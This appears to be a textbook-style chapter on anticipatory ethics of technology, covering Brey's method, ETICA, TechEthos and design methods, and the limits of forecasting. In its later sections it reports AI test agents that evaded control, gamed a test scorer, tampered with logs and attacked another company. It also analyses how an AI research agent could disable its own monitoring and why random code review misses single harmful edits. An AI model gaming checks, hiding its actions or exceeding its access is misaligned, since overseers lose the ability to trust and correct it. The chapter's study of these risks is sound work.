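In vitro fertilisation was once deeply controversial, and in many countries it no longer is. An early assessment based on the morals of the day would have used a standard that was about to change, partly because of the technique itself. Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding designed their techno-ethical scenarios (2010) to allow for such changes. Brey describes the method as having three steps.

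1. *Sketch the moral landscape.* The analyst describes the technology and the current beliefs, practices and rules that bear on it. In the three researchers' own study, these concerned medical experiments on people, which they expected advances in molecular medicine to alter.
2. *Generate controversies.* The analyst collects the promises people make for the technology, works out the likely objections, and then the replies to those objections. A catalogue of arguments from earlier disputes over new technologies supplies the patterns. Critics may doubt that the technology works, for example, or object that it violates rights, distributes its benefits unfairly or makes for a worse life.
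3. *Judge how the dispute will end.* The analyst picks the most plausible resolution and writes it into a scenario. The study's scenario was set in Dutch society between 2010 and 2030.

Brey objects that this method predicts moral debate without judging its merits. An accurate prediction could omit a serious problem inside an opaque system because the public never notices it, and include a years-long dispute that rests on a misunderstanding.

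The scenarios also do not distinguish moral progress from resignation. Many people would call the acceptance of in vitro fertilisation progress, but people who get so used to surveillance that they stop minding it may only have become resigned. Both would appear in a scenario as settled controversies. Someone still has to judge whether people were right to stop minding, because none of the three steps covers that.

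### The ETICA project

The EU-funded ETICA project studied emerging information and communication technologies. Its researchers assumed that any single forecast is biased and that many forecasts together are more reliable. They collected government, scientific and company texts about each technology and used them to describe a range of likely products and uses. They also analyzed the literature statistically to find which ethical concepts writers associated with each technology.

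The ethical work had three stages. In the identification stage, the researchers entered the problems in a table called the "normative issues matrix". For robots, an analyst would list the problems of household helpers, companions and soldiers separately, and add general ones such as the privacy risk from a robot's sensors. In the evaluation stage they weighed and ranked the problems, and in the governance stage they wrote recommendations for policymakers.

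Brey calls ETICA possibly the most elaborate approach before his own, but he doubts the reliability of its sources. Many of the texts it drew on used no forecasting method, and some were companies' visions of the future, which are partly advertising. Combining such texts helps only if their errors are independent, and they may not be, because writers on new technology read one another. Brey also found many of the project's results generic after all. Its analysis of robotics, for example, covered only a few types of robot in detail.

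### Anticipatory technology ethics

Brey's own method, anticipatory technology ethics, keeps ETICA's stages of identification and evaluation and puts a more careful foresight stage before them. The analyst works on three levels:

- The *technology* level covers a set of techniques before anyone has made a product from them, such as the splitting and fusing of atomic nuclei.
- The *artifact* level covers products and procedures, such as reactors, bombs and the irradiation of food.
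- The *application* level covers a particular use of a product, by particular people in a particular setting.

On the first two levels, a problem can be inherent, it can follow from almost every use, as when a petrol car emits greenhouse gases, or it can be a specific risk, such as the risk that somebody will track a smartphone's owner. On the application level, the analyst considers the purpose of the use and its unintended effects on users and on everyone else.

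Brey illustrates the levels with ambient intelligence, meaning surroundings full of hidden electronics that sense people and respond to them. At the technology level, people will often not know that the electronics are collecting data about them, because the electronics are invisible by design. At the artifact level, a device that infers emotions threatens privacy whatever its purpose. At the application level, a system that asks for its user's consent before acting fails if the user is a small child.

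Brey thinks consulting engineers is usually enough for the technology level. The other two levels need forecasts, which analysts can take from existing studies or expert panels. In the Delphi method, for example, experts answer questions anonymously, read a summary of one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. Even science fiction can supply ideas, provided someone checks whether they are feasible. In his later survey of the field, Brey suggests that it may be more effective to start from a value such as privacy and explore only the futures that affect it. He also cites the philosopher Federica Lucivero's warning that scientists and engineers tend to promote optimistic visions that help them sell their ideas.

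In the identification stage, the analyst compares each description with a checklist covering harms, rights, justice and well-being. The checklist has several times as many entries as Palm and Hansson's, but Brey knows it is incomplete. Few checklists would prompt an analyst to ask whether robots should have rights, so he also has the analyst search the literature and consider the moral intuitions of the people affected. In the evaluation stage, the analyst assesses how serious each problem is, how likely it is to become significant, and which values conflict. The analyst may then propose design changes, assign responsibilities or advise governments.

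A complete forecast would cover every field of use, type of user and combination with other technologies, and Brey concedes that most analysts will lack the time and money for one. He also admits that parts of the method still lack detail.

### Two revisions of Brey's method

Researchers on TechEthos, another European Union project, applied the method to climate engineering, neurotechnologies and digital extended reality, including virtual reality. In *From speculation to reality*, Umbrello, Bernstein and colleagues (2023) report that Brey's method gave too little weight to foresight, relied mainly on experts, left time horizons unclear and focused on harms at the expense of benefits. They also replaced its three levels with a finer series. In this series, climate engineering is a family of technologies, carbon capture and storage is a technology within it, and direct air capture is a technique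 that a company may apply at a particular industrial site.

Their revised analysis has six steps:

1. Describe the object, such as virtual reality for training.
2. Examine the philosophical questions behind it, such as whether material reality is preferable to virtual reality.
3. Identify the values at stake, such as dignity and transparency.
4. Study the stories people tell about the technology, such as "The rich get richer, the poor get poorer", for moral assumptions they might not state outright.
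5. Observe and interview the main stakeholders, with those stories as a starting point.
6. Write questions for designers, such as who profits if the system changes its users' behaviour.

Their most contentious change is to replace likely futures with plausible ones. Any claim that something is likely can be challenged with "according to whom?", so they write several contrasting scenarios and require only that each be internally consistent. This helps with catastrophic risks, because a panel cannot discard a scenario merely by rating it improbable. But consistency is a weak test, since an invented story can also be consistent. Hansson (2024), in *Ethics and technology assessment*, complains that focusing on unrealistic scenarios has often impeded the ethics of emerging technology. Without at least rough probabilities, a panel also cannot tell which early remedies are worth their cost.

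*An Ethical Framework for Emerging Technologies* (Bhalla, Brooks and colleagues, 2025) combines the revised method with futures studies and ethical impact assessment. In an ethical impact assessment, developers and stakeholders work through a long list of questions, such as whether every citizen will have access to a service. Brey thinks such assessments suit a concrete project with a known design better than a technology whose uses are still unclear. The combined framework has eleven elements, which users may take in any order.

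Two of these elements fill gaps. The first is a comparison with not using the technology, since leaving a helpful technology unused can also do harm. For example, Bhalla and colleagues note that climate change might hurt more people without carbon dioxide removal. The second is a check, at set times, on whether the framework has had any effect, such as changing developers' practices. Changes in practice would show uptake but not benefit, and developers would need to check both, as the Veterans Health Administration's teams do. Bhalla and colleagues say that nobody has tested the framework in industry and that they do not know how effective it is.

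### From findings to designs

Engineers work from specifications, so a principle such as "respect privacy" has to be translated into specific requirements. For ambient intelligence, Brey suggests measures such as storing less personal data, encrypting what remains and obtaining informed consent. Several methods exist for doing this translation systematically.

The computer scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed value sensitive design from the 1990s onwards. It consists of three kinds of investigation that designers repeat and combine. In the conceptual part, they work out whom a system affects and what the relevant values mean. In the empirical part, they study how those people behave and what they care about. In the technical part, they examine which features support or obstruct the values. Friedman's group applied the method to web browsers and cookies, the small files that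 sites store on a visitor's computer. They analysed what informed consent would require, compared existing browsers with that standard, and built tools that made incoming cookies visible to users.

Van de Poel describes the translation of values into design requirements as a hierarchy, with values at the top, norms in the middle and requirements at the bottom. In his example of housing for laying hens, the value is animal welfare, one norm is that the hens have enough living space, and the requirement is a minimum floor area per bird. An inspector can measure floor area, but a farmer can meet the requirement with hens that are miserable for some other reason. Any design can similarly meet its requirements without fulfilling the values behind them.

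Ethics by design usually begins with a settled list of values and assigns tasks to each phase of development, from setting objectives to final testing. In 2021 the European Commission published such guidance for AI projects seeking its research funding. Developers know from the start what they have to do, which is a practical advantage over value sensitive design, but they are less likely to discover a value that the list omits.

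The IEEE, an international association of engineers, published its standard IEEE 7000 in 2021. An organisation that follows it explores the context in which people will use a system, finds out which values matter to stakeholders and ranks them. It then writes "ethical value requirements", treats threats to them as risks that the design must reduce, and keeps records that others can inspect. Engineers are used to working with standards, so they may take this one more seriously than a philosopher's essay. But the standard governs only the process, so a company could follow every step and still build something dangerous if nobody it consulted had thought of the danger.

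Some organisations place an ethicist inside the development team, a role close to Palm and Hansson's sparring partner. An embedded ethicist hears about design choices while they are still suggestions and can ask engineers what a term means. But working so closely with the team makes it harder to stay independent, because an ethicist who shares its deadlines and employer may come to share its optimism. Embedded ethicists also usually have no power to delay the work.

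### An AI agent that does AI research

Suppose a company plans an AI agent that carries out AI research. Given a goal, the agent designs experiments, writes the code, trains and tests models, and decides what to try next. In the foresight stage, an analyst would interview the engineers, collect existing forecasts and perhaps run a Delphi panel. Brey thinks people can know the near-term effects of products already in development moderately well, but probably cannot know whether robots will have superhuman intelligence within thirty years. By that standard, the analyst could forecast the agent's first year of use moderately well, but predicting what its successors will be able to do is much closer to the question about robots.

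Sorted by Brey's levels, the problems might look like this:

| Level | What the analyst describes | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI systems that learn from data and feedback and can do research | Developers cannot read a system's aims from its code; people hand over decisions about what to build; better agents may help to build still better ones, faster than anyone can test them |
| Artifact | This agent, with its coding tools, computing budget and memory | It may be able to edit the software that monitors it or start copies of itself; thieves could steal it; its errors may pass into the models it trains |
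| Application | The agent at work for a given team, on a given task | The task may be harmful; researchers may lose the skill to check results; the public bears a risk it never agreed to |

Cases that look identical on the other two levels can differ at the application level. If the agent tunes a speech recogniser for a hospital and a researcher reads every result, the problems are modest. They are more serious if the same agent trains the company's most capable model overnight, a week before a launch, or runs the safety tests on its own successor, because a flaw in its judgement could make it miss the same flaw in the new system.

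This example also shows a weakness in Brey's advice to rely on engineers for the technology level. The physicists who developed nuclear power understood fission well enough to know that it would leave waste, but AI engineers do not have comparable knowledge of the aims a system has acquired. The analyst therefore has to use other sources as well, and may have to leave the most important question, what those aims are, unanswered.

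The values start to conflict in the evaluation stage. An AI agent with wide access to computers does research faster, and some of that research may save lives, but the agent is also harder to supervise. To weigh faster research against harder supervision, the analyst needs a precise account of what supervision would require.

### Turning human oversight into checkable conditions

Brey calls this step operationalisation, which means describing a value in terms of the real-world conditions that would fulfil or frustrate it. He defines information privacy as a right to control access to information about oneself, so the condition is that people actually have that control. Human oversight can be treated the same way. As a working definition, people oversee the agent if they know what it is doing, understand it well enough to judge it, and can stop it or reverse its work before serious harm occurs.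 Each part of this definition yields testable conditions.

| Condition | Check |
|---|---|
| A complete record of the agent's actions exists, and the agent cannot alter it | Security staff try to delete entries using only the agent's permissions |
| Reviewers recognise harmful changes | A separate team plants faults in the code and counts how many the reviewers find |
| A named person can stop every copy of the agent | Managers hold unannounced drills and time them |
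| The company can undo the agent's work | Staff restore earlier code and models, and confirm that nothing newer is still running |
| Nobody suffers for stopping the agent | Outsiders interview staff in confidence and compare past stops with past alarms |

Another possible requirement comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's philosophical account of "meaningful human control", which Umbrello and colleagues cite. On that account, a system's actions must be traceable to a person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. For the agent, this could mean that a named researcher approves each large training run and can explain its purpose to a colleague without looking it up.

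Conditions like these can reveal that oversight is ineffective in practice. Suppose the agent makes 400 changes to the company's code each day and reviewers have time to read 40, chosen at random. Even if they recognise every harmful change they read, they have only a 10 per cent chance of catching a single harmful change. With *k* harmful changes, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9^*k*, which is about 52 per cent for seven changes and 90 per cent for 22. Random sampling is therefore a reasonable way to discover that an agent is often careless, but a poor defence when one change could do the damage, such as an edit that disables the monitoring software. The company would do better to have people read every change that affects monitoring, permissions or the training of other models, and to sample the rest.

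Reviewers who find every fault that people planted may still miss one that a more capable system has hidden well, and better numbers would not remove this limit. A system with a wrong aim would also have reason to behave properly during a drill. Failing one of these checks is therefore strong evidence that people do not control the agent, while passing them all is weaker evidence that they do. Operationalisation does not determine the pass marks, so the analyst still has to decide, for example, whether a stop within one minute is fast enough.

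### Catastrophic risks that the checklists omit

Palm and Hansson's nine-item list does not explicitly include catastrophe or irreversible harm. An analyst could discuss the research agent's power under "control, influence and power", but would more naturally use that heading for the power of companies and governments. Brey's longer list includes bodily harm, harms to society, the right to life and justice between generations. Human extinction would fall under nearly every entry. Yet an analyst could write a sensible paragraph about the research agent under each one without considering how people might lose control of it.

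Both lists consist mainly of things that people value and a technology might damage. They work well when the route from product to damage is obvious, as with a camera and privacy. The catastrophic risks of a research agent depend on less familiar routes, and at least four of these have no entry:

- The agent, or a system it builds, may resist correction, which would disable the remedy for every other problem.
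- The harm may be permanent.
- Each improvement may be acceptable by itself while the series outruns people's ability to test it.
- Copies of one system share its flaws, so they may all fail together, including any copies that the company uses as safety checkers.

Brey's method does allow for such risks. His example of a specific risk on the technology level is "grey goo", the runaway nanorobots that were the subject of an earlier controversy, and he tells analysts to search the literature as well as the checklist. TechEthos researchers also asked experts about irreversibility in interviews. An analyst who knew the literature would therefore probably find the four routes, but one who relied on the checklist probably would not. Adding questions about them to the checklist would take little work. For instance, a developer could be required to explain who would notice if the analysis was wrong,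 and what that person could still do about it.

Hansson's complaint about unrealistic scenarios applies here too, since an analyst who treats every imaginable disaster as a finding will soon lose the engineers' attention. As a compromise, the analyst can explain how each listed problem would come about and name an observation that would make it more or less credible. For the third route, the company could record how long its safety tests take and how often the agent produces a model that needs them. If testing takes three weeks and a new model arrives every two, the company can tell that the backlog will grow before anything has gone wrong.

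The company then decides separately what to do about the backlog. These methods end in design changes, assigned responsibilities or recommendations to policymakers, and none of them specifies in advance a finding that would stop the project.

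## How well ethical problems can be foreseen

A company needs some reason to believe an ethicist's finding before it delays a product because of it. The methods of anticipation produce long lists of possible problems, but these lists can still be wrong. Since the 2000s, critics have complained that many ethicists worry about futures that will never happen. Other researchers have examined how well computer scientists foresee the effects of their own work, and some early warnings about AI are now old enough to compare with what happened.

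### Turning an "if" into a "then"

In the mid-2000s ethicists were debating whether nanotechnology might one day give people unlimited lifespans, or minds linked directly to machines. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to the way they argued in *If and Then* (2007). He described a kind of sentence that opens with a possible technology and ends with a consequence that demands attention now. The speaker treats the technology as inevitable by the end of the sentence, even though it is improbable at the start.

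Life extension is one of his examples. It is reasonable to say that if people could halt ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the shortened version, anyone who doubts the research today is already complicit in murder. On this argument, people must support the research, although nobody has shown that it can succeed.

Nordmann thinks such foresight depends on credulity and deserves little respect for that reason alone. He also thinks its questions often make no sense. People could judge the lives of radically altered beings only by a fixed idea of human nature or by the standards of the present, which is assumed to be gone by then. His most practical complaint is that ethical concern is scarce, so considering incredible futures takes time away from developments already under way.

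He contrasts all this with global warming. People first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible, without assuming any new scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways to slow it. He remarks that nobody was calling for an ethics of life in a world under water. For new technologies, he would ask why anyone should accept a particular promise about the future instead of asking what the future will bring.

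The climate example also counts against his view. Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide from burning coal could warm the planet, decades before anyone could measure the warming. People who wait for a visible trend before becoming concerned face the Collingridge dilemma, because by then the technology is hard to change.

Nordmann also criticizes Bostrom's argument about AI. Bostrom had written that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could turn out false, so people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann accuses him of inferring equal odds from a lack of certainty. That is a little unfair, since Bostrom's conclusion requires only that the odds are not negligible. But Nordmann is right that "nobody can rule it out" is a very low standard. He distinguishes what the laws of nature permit from what people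 can actually build, and a great many things that are physically possible are beyond our ability to build.

Nearly twenty years later, his own examples of bad speculation offer a small test of his advice. In one, molecular manufacturing arrives within 20 to 50 years, so economists must prepare for global abundance. In another, machines gain more agency, so legislators must rewrite criminal codes to hold them responsible. Global abundance has not arrived, but the question of who is responsible for a machine's conduct became pressing in 2026, when AI agents being tested at one company broke into another. Someone who dismissed both questions in 2007 would have saved time on the first but lost time on the second, and could not have told from the form of the two sentences which question would become pressing.

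### Roache's reply

In 2008, the philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann that a ban on speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics. She considered the dispute about speculation a distraction and argued that ethicists and scientists should concentrate on whatever does most to promote what is valuable. This will sometimes mean preparing for an unlikely outcome because it would be so harmful, which ordinary cost-benefit analysis also permits.

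Her reply addresses the complaint that concern is scarce by giving a rule for allocating it. But like the 2 per cent threshold, the rule requires probabilities that nobody has for an unprecedented technology. Spending an afternoon on one remote catastrophe is worthwhile only if there is some reason to choose it over the many others that people could imagine just as easily.

Most later writers take a position between the two. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) repeats the worry that unlikely scenarios crowd out pressing issues, but allows that a low-probability scenario might deserve serious attention if its impact could be vast. It also notes that Nordmann himself, in later work with Arie Rip, accepted controlled speculation as essential. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* defends speculation partly because it lets people raise questions that would otherwise go unvoiced.

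Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, accepts speculation if its writers make clear what sort of knowledge they are relying on. He calls the result explorative philosophy rather than applied ethics. The label is useful in practice because an exploratory conclusion can justify looking for evidence, even though it is a poor reason to cancel a project.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) proposes a "sociotechnical speculative ethics", whose practitioners would model the future as accurately as they can from the best available evidence about the technology, its users and the social setting. Scenarios would have to fit this evidence as well as be internally consistent, which raises the question of how accurate such models have been.

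### Why nobody knows how accurate the methods are

Brey, whose own method depends on forecasts, admitted in his 2017 survey that past foresight studies had often been "completely off". He believed that newer techniques were more sophisticated, but conceded that their reliability was hard to assess because nobody had tested them thoroughly. He also noted that analysts had shifted from predicting the future to describing plausible and possible futures, and had changed their standards of success accordingly. This approach allows analysts to be honest about uncertainty, but it makes their skill harder to judge, because a claim that something is possible isn't proved wrong when it fails to happen.

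No thorough test of methods for forecasting ethical problems seems to have followed. HLRS's undated blog post *What is anticipatory ethics about?* criticizes Brey and later reviewers for not evaluating how well any forecasting method performs. It also gives the opinion, without testing it, that such methods do no better than chance.

A proper trial would be slow but need relatively little money. Before a product's launch, one group of analysts would list the problems they expected, with a date for each and a description of the event that would confirm it. A second group would compile its list only by questioning the engineers for an hour. Some years later, assessors who did not know which group had written which list would record the problems that had occurred, including those on neither list.

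Even then, a sound warning could look like a false alarm because someone acted on it. If an analyst warns that a household device will leak recordings, for example, the engineers may remove the microphone, and no recordings will leak. Assessors would have to check whether anyone had acted on a warning before counting it as wrong.

### What AI researchers wrote when a conference asked them

In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the leading machine learning conferences, required each paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering both positive and negative consequences for society. They accepted almost 1,900 papers, which meant that a large number of researchers had to try to foresee the effects of their work at the same time.

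For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) put AI research papers in random order and read 300 of their broader impact statements, stopping when new ones added little. They based their categories on what they read and then counted how many statements fell under each.

| Subject | Share of the 300 statements |
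|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21.3% |
| Privacy | 19.3% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs and productivity | 6.3% |
| Media, including misinformation | 6% |

Efficiency, the most common of these subjects, is mostly a technical merit, and many researchers never said what society would gain from it. None of the categories concerns people losing control of a system, though remarks about robustness or safe use may have come close to the subject. Nearly two-thirds of the statements identified who might feel the effects. Only 31 of the 300 gave any indication of when, and it was little more than "immediate" or "in the long run". A warning without a date or a recognisable event can never turn out false, so few of these statements could be judged right or wrong today.

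Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analysed all 1,898 papers. In about 10 per cent, the researchers had effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". This share was 25 per cent in theoretical work and 2 per cent in applications. The average statement was 169 words long. Synonyms for "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement and synonyms for "negative" 3.6 times. Synonyms for "strength" appeared 1.3 times and synonyms for "limitation" 0.6 times. Ashurst and colleagues call these word counts a crude measure, because a researcher can imply a benefit, such as a use in medicine, without using any of the listed words.

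In a small survey by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault, cited by Ashurst and colleagues, the vast majority of respondents had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Only 16 per cent had asked anyone outside their team for help. The organisers gave little guidance and had said that they would not reject any paper solely because of its statement. The two analyses are therefore good evidence of what researchers write quickly at the end of a project, but rather weak evidence of what they could foresee with more effort. In 2021 the organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist.

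Some did try. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came with OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a language model that preceded ChatGPT. Some of the paper's contributors had worked mainly on these questions. The statement discussed misuse, fairness and energy use, which people have argued about ever since. A company's own agents breaking into another firm's systems does not fit well under any of its headings. It would be harsh to call that a failure, because GPT-3 produced text and could not operate a computer, and the conference had asked about the paper in hand. Still, the most conscientious statement of the year dealt with GPT-3 itself, not the later systems that could act on their own.

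### Why researchers seldom look ahead

Lack of time is only part of the explanation. For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists from ten North American institutions for 30 to 45 minutes each. Nine worked mainly in AI or a related area. All 20 said that researchers ought to consider the unintended consequences of their work, and 18 had already experienced at least one. Yet none looked for such consequences proactively. Ten said they spent too little time on this, and four said they spent none. The interviewees thought about consequences when a funder, an ethics committee or a conference made them.

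Some researchers assumed that the ethics committee would catch any problem, although American committees exist to protect study participants and do not review effects on society at large. Some trusted their good intentions. Others thought too few people would use their work for it to matter. One of them released a prototype language system expecting little interest, and the public then tried more than a million inputs designed to make it fail. Another researcher learned of a problem from comments on Reddit and changed research topics.

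An unintended consequence can still be foreseeable, and Do and colleagues deliberately include such cases. The 18 researchers' experiences therefore do not show that foresight is impossible, since a few hours of thought might have caught some of the problems. One doctoral student's adviser did foresee that a research idea could have harmful uses, and rejected it for that reason.

Twenty interviews cannot show how common these habits are. But the admissions are fairly credible, because interviewees who wanted to impress would be more likely to exaggerate their foresight than to deny having any.

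The interviewees wanted a procedure and examples of past mistakes. *BLIP* (2024) describes a tool that supplies the examples. It uses a language model to pick out harms from online articles about technology, then summarises and sorts them. In trials, 15 researchers listed more consequences, and more varied ones, with the tool than from memory or with a web search. *Crowdsourcing Impacts* (2022) uses a crowd instead, on the view that no individual or small group can think of every ethical angle of an automated decision.

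Both tools lead people to list more possible problems, which helps those who would otherwise list none. Such trials do not establish whether the additional problems would actually occur. A tool that draws on past harms will also work best for technologies that resemble earlier ones, so the developer of another photo-sharing app can learn much more from it than the developer of the first AI agent to do research.

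### Old predictions and what happened

Brey's 2017 survey contains a few predictions specific enough to check. He was fairly confident that household robots designed to collect personal information would create new privacy risks, and the ETICA project had already listed robots' sensors as a privacy risk. In 2022 *MIT Technology Review* reported that contract workers had shared intimate images taken by test versions of a robot vacuum cleaner. The prediction was right, but it took little foresight, since a camera that moves around a home is a privacy risk almost by definition.

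Brey also thought it likely that people could use advanced 3D printers to make illegal weapons. An American had already fired a printed pistol in 2013, so this does not count as a successful prediction.

His doubt that anyone could foresee superhuman robots thirty years ahead is harder to assess, because it is a claim about the limits of knowledge and the period runs until 2047. He also ties superhuman intelligence to consciousness, although a system would not have to be conscious to be dangerous.

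A forecast that Nordmann quotes from the draft minutes of a workshop is more useful, because it has a number and a date. Devices that let paralysed people spell out words through brain signals had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the minutes, "a similar rate of progress" might bring them to the speed of natural speech by 2020. Neither of the obvious calculations gives that date. If the speed had kept rising by the same number of bits each year, users would have reached about 22 letters a minute in 2020. If it had kept multiplying by 20 every four years, it would have passed ordinary speech, at about 150 words a minute, in about 2013.

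In 2023 two American teams reported in *Nature* that implants had let people with paralysis produce 62 and 78 words a minute. The workshop predicted the right kind of device but the wrong date. Nordmann had good reason to distrust the extrapolation, but he would have been wrong to conclude that such devices were not worth thinking about.

A forecaster can be right about the type of an event but wrong about its date, form or severity. An engineer who wants to prevent a fault mainly needs to know its type, while a government deciding how much to spend needs some idea of date and severity. Nanayakkara, Diakopoulos and Hullman (2020), in *Anticipatory Ethics and the Role of Uncertainty*, recommend that people who conjecture about a technology's consequences systematically consider which uncertainties their conjectures contain.

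### Two warnings and the Hugging Face incident

In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener published one of the earliest warnings about machines with the wrong aim in *Science*. He argued that if people cannot easily interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really want. He imagined a machine that learns to play war games. If its rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, it might win on points in a way that destroyed the country.

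In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and five other AI researchers, described specific ways that AI systems could go wrong. One was "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its vision. Another was that a system might damage things its designers had left out of its goal.

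In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covers OpenAI's own investigation, which the company published the following month. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gave an outside account the same day. The three investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They describe a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

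In a short summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports about 1,200 agents on the board, running in separate test environments. Within four hours they had found a general way to cheat on the test. They then worked for days to make the scoring program accept the cheating, and their efforts included attempts to tamper with logs.

| | The warnings of 1960 and 2016 | The incident of July 2026 |
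|---|---|---|
| Type | A machine pursues the measure of success instead of the purpose behind it | Agents worked to deceive the scorer of a test |
| Form | A war-game machine; a robot that switches off its own vision | About 1,200 agents that shared a message board and attacked an outside company |
| Date | None given | 66 and 10 years later |
| Severity | From a badly cleaned room to the loss of a nation | An attack of several days, which people could investigate afterwards |

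The match in type is close. Wiener and Amodei's group both said the fault would lie in the gap between a score and its purpose, so the match is more significant than it would be for a vague warning that machines might misbehave, which would fit almost any accident.

Wiener's warning of 1960 shows that people can foresee a type of failure decades ahead, but not how often they do. People remember it because it proved accurate. His earlier book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) predicted that automatic machinery would cause unemployment so severe that the depression of the 1930s would seem a joke by comparison, but American unemployment has not returned to the levels of the 1930s since. The "grey goo" warning has not come true either. Measuring how often people foresee such failures would require counting every warning that well-informed people gave about computers from 1950 onwards, along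 with the troubles that none of them mentioned.

A similar outcome also does not prove a similar cause. The agents may have learned in training to value a high score for its own sake, the wording of the test may have encouraged them, or there may be another explanation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says that to find the cause, outside researchers would need to run the models themselves and reproduce the behaviour, read full transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Removing parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changed would also help, but six days on the premises was not enough time for all of this work.

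The incident is relevant to the dispute over whether small early failures of AI resemble large later ones. Researchers had seen reward hacking in simple game-playing programs around the time of the 2016 paper, and the agents of 2026 did something recognisably similar on a much larger scale. This gives some support to the view that people can learn about later failures by studying weak systems. It is less encouraging about prevention, because one of the paper's six authors worked at OpenAI, and the company's agents still attacked someone else's computers ten years later. The paper's warning was specific enough to suggest precautions, such as making sure that an agent cannot reach its scorer or alter its own logs, but somebody still had to take them and check that they worked.

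### Why most alarms about rare hazards are false

Even a good method of anticipating ethical problems produces mostly false alarms when real hazards are rare. Suppose ethicists suspect 1,000 hazards in a new technology, of which 50 are real. A method that flags 80 per cent of the real hazards and 20 per cent of the others would flag 40 real hazards and 190 false ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
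|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not real | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Of the 230 flagged hazards, 40 are real, or about 17 per cent. As a formula, this is (0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95). A flag more than triples the probability that a hazard is real, but about five in six flags are still wrong. Because unreal hazards far outnumber real ones, reducing mistaken flags helps more than catching more real hazards. If the method found every real hazard but still flagged 20 per cent of the others, the share of flagged hazards that are real would rise only to 21 per cent. If it still missed a fifth of the real hazards but flagged just 5 per cent of the others, that share would rise to 46 per cent.

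Applying a second method with the same error rates to the flagged hazards would also raise the figure to 46 per cent, but it would miss 8 more real hazards. This holds only if the two methods err independently, which is as doubtful here as for ETICA's pooled sources.

Nordmann would point to the 190 false alarms that waste people's time. Roache could answer that the waste may be worth it, depending on how the cost of fixes compares with the losses they prevent. Suppose again that a fix costs 1 and prevents a loss of 50. Ignoring all 1,000 hazards would cost 2,500 in losses, and fixing all of them would cost 1,000. Fixing only the flagged ones would cost 230, plus 500 in losses from the ten real hazards that the method missed. That total of 730 is lower than either alternative, so the method is worth having even though most of its alarms are false.

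The result changes when losses are very large. One in 77 of the unflagged hazards is real, so once a loss exceeds 77 times the cost of a fix, fixing everything is cheaper than fixing only the flagged hazards. If each loss were 5,000, relying on the flags would cost 50,230, while fixing everything would still cost 1,000. The absence of a flag is therefore no reason to skip a cheap precaution against a catastrophe. But some precautions are expensive, and a company cannot halt a project for each of 1,000 suspicions. It would have to start with the flagged hazards and work down the list, even though the worst hazard might be near the bottom.

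The example favours the method in two ways. The 1,000 hazards are all ones that somebody had already suspected, so the table omits any danger that nobody thought of. The error rates are also invented, because no one has measured them for any of the methods that ethicists use. If the method flagged 40 per cent of the unreal hazards instead of 20, fewer than one in ten of the hazards it flagged would be real.

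Companies could begin to measure the rates by going back to the risk lists they wrote for old products and recording what became of each risk. Ashurst and colleagues have published the whole set of NeurIPS statements, so researchers could also draw a sample of those, discard the ones too vague to judge, and compare the rest with how people have since used the work.

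## Codes of ethics and the case for making AI development a profession

Someone at a company may foresee a hazard that nobody there has a duty to act on. Professions assign such duties through codes of ethics, which make members personally answerable for how their work affects the public. Engineers and computing professionals have codes that deal with foreseeable harm, but most people who build AI systems can ignore them without hurting their careers. Some researchers therefore want to make AI development a licensed profession, modeled on medicine.

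### What the codes require about foreseeable harm

The 2019 revision of the NSPE code begins with the paramountcy clause. Its more specific provisions on danger mostly apply once an engineer already expects trouble. She must tell her client or employer if she believes a project will fail. If someone overrules her judgement "under circumstances that endanger life or property", she must notify the employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". If a client insists on plans that violate engineering standards, she must inform the authorities and withdraw. Engineers are only "encouraged" to follow the principles of sustainable development for the sake of later generations. None of these provisions obliges an engineer to look for a hazard that nobody has suspected. That duty comes from the general requirement of due care, which Harris reads into the paramountcy clause.

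The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals, is more explicit about foresight. It revised its code in 2018 for the first time since 1992. One reason, according to Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code*, was concern about unintended consequences, because software no longer affects only a few specific places. The code adopted by ACM (2018) includes these duties:

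- Computing professionals should begin with "careful consideration of potential impacts" on everyone a decision affects, and should analyse the emergent properties of systems.
- They should take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, they must reassess it often as it evolves in use, or not deploy it.
- They must report signs of risk. If leaders do nothing, whistleblowing may be necessary, although careless reports can do harm too.
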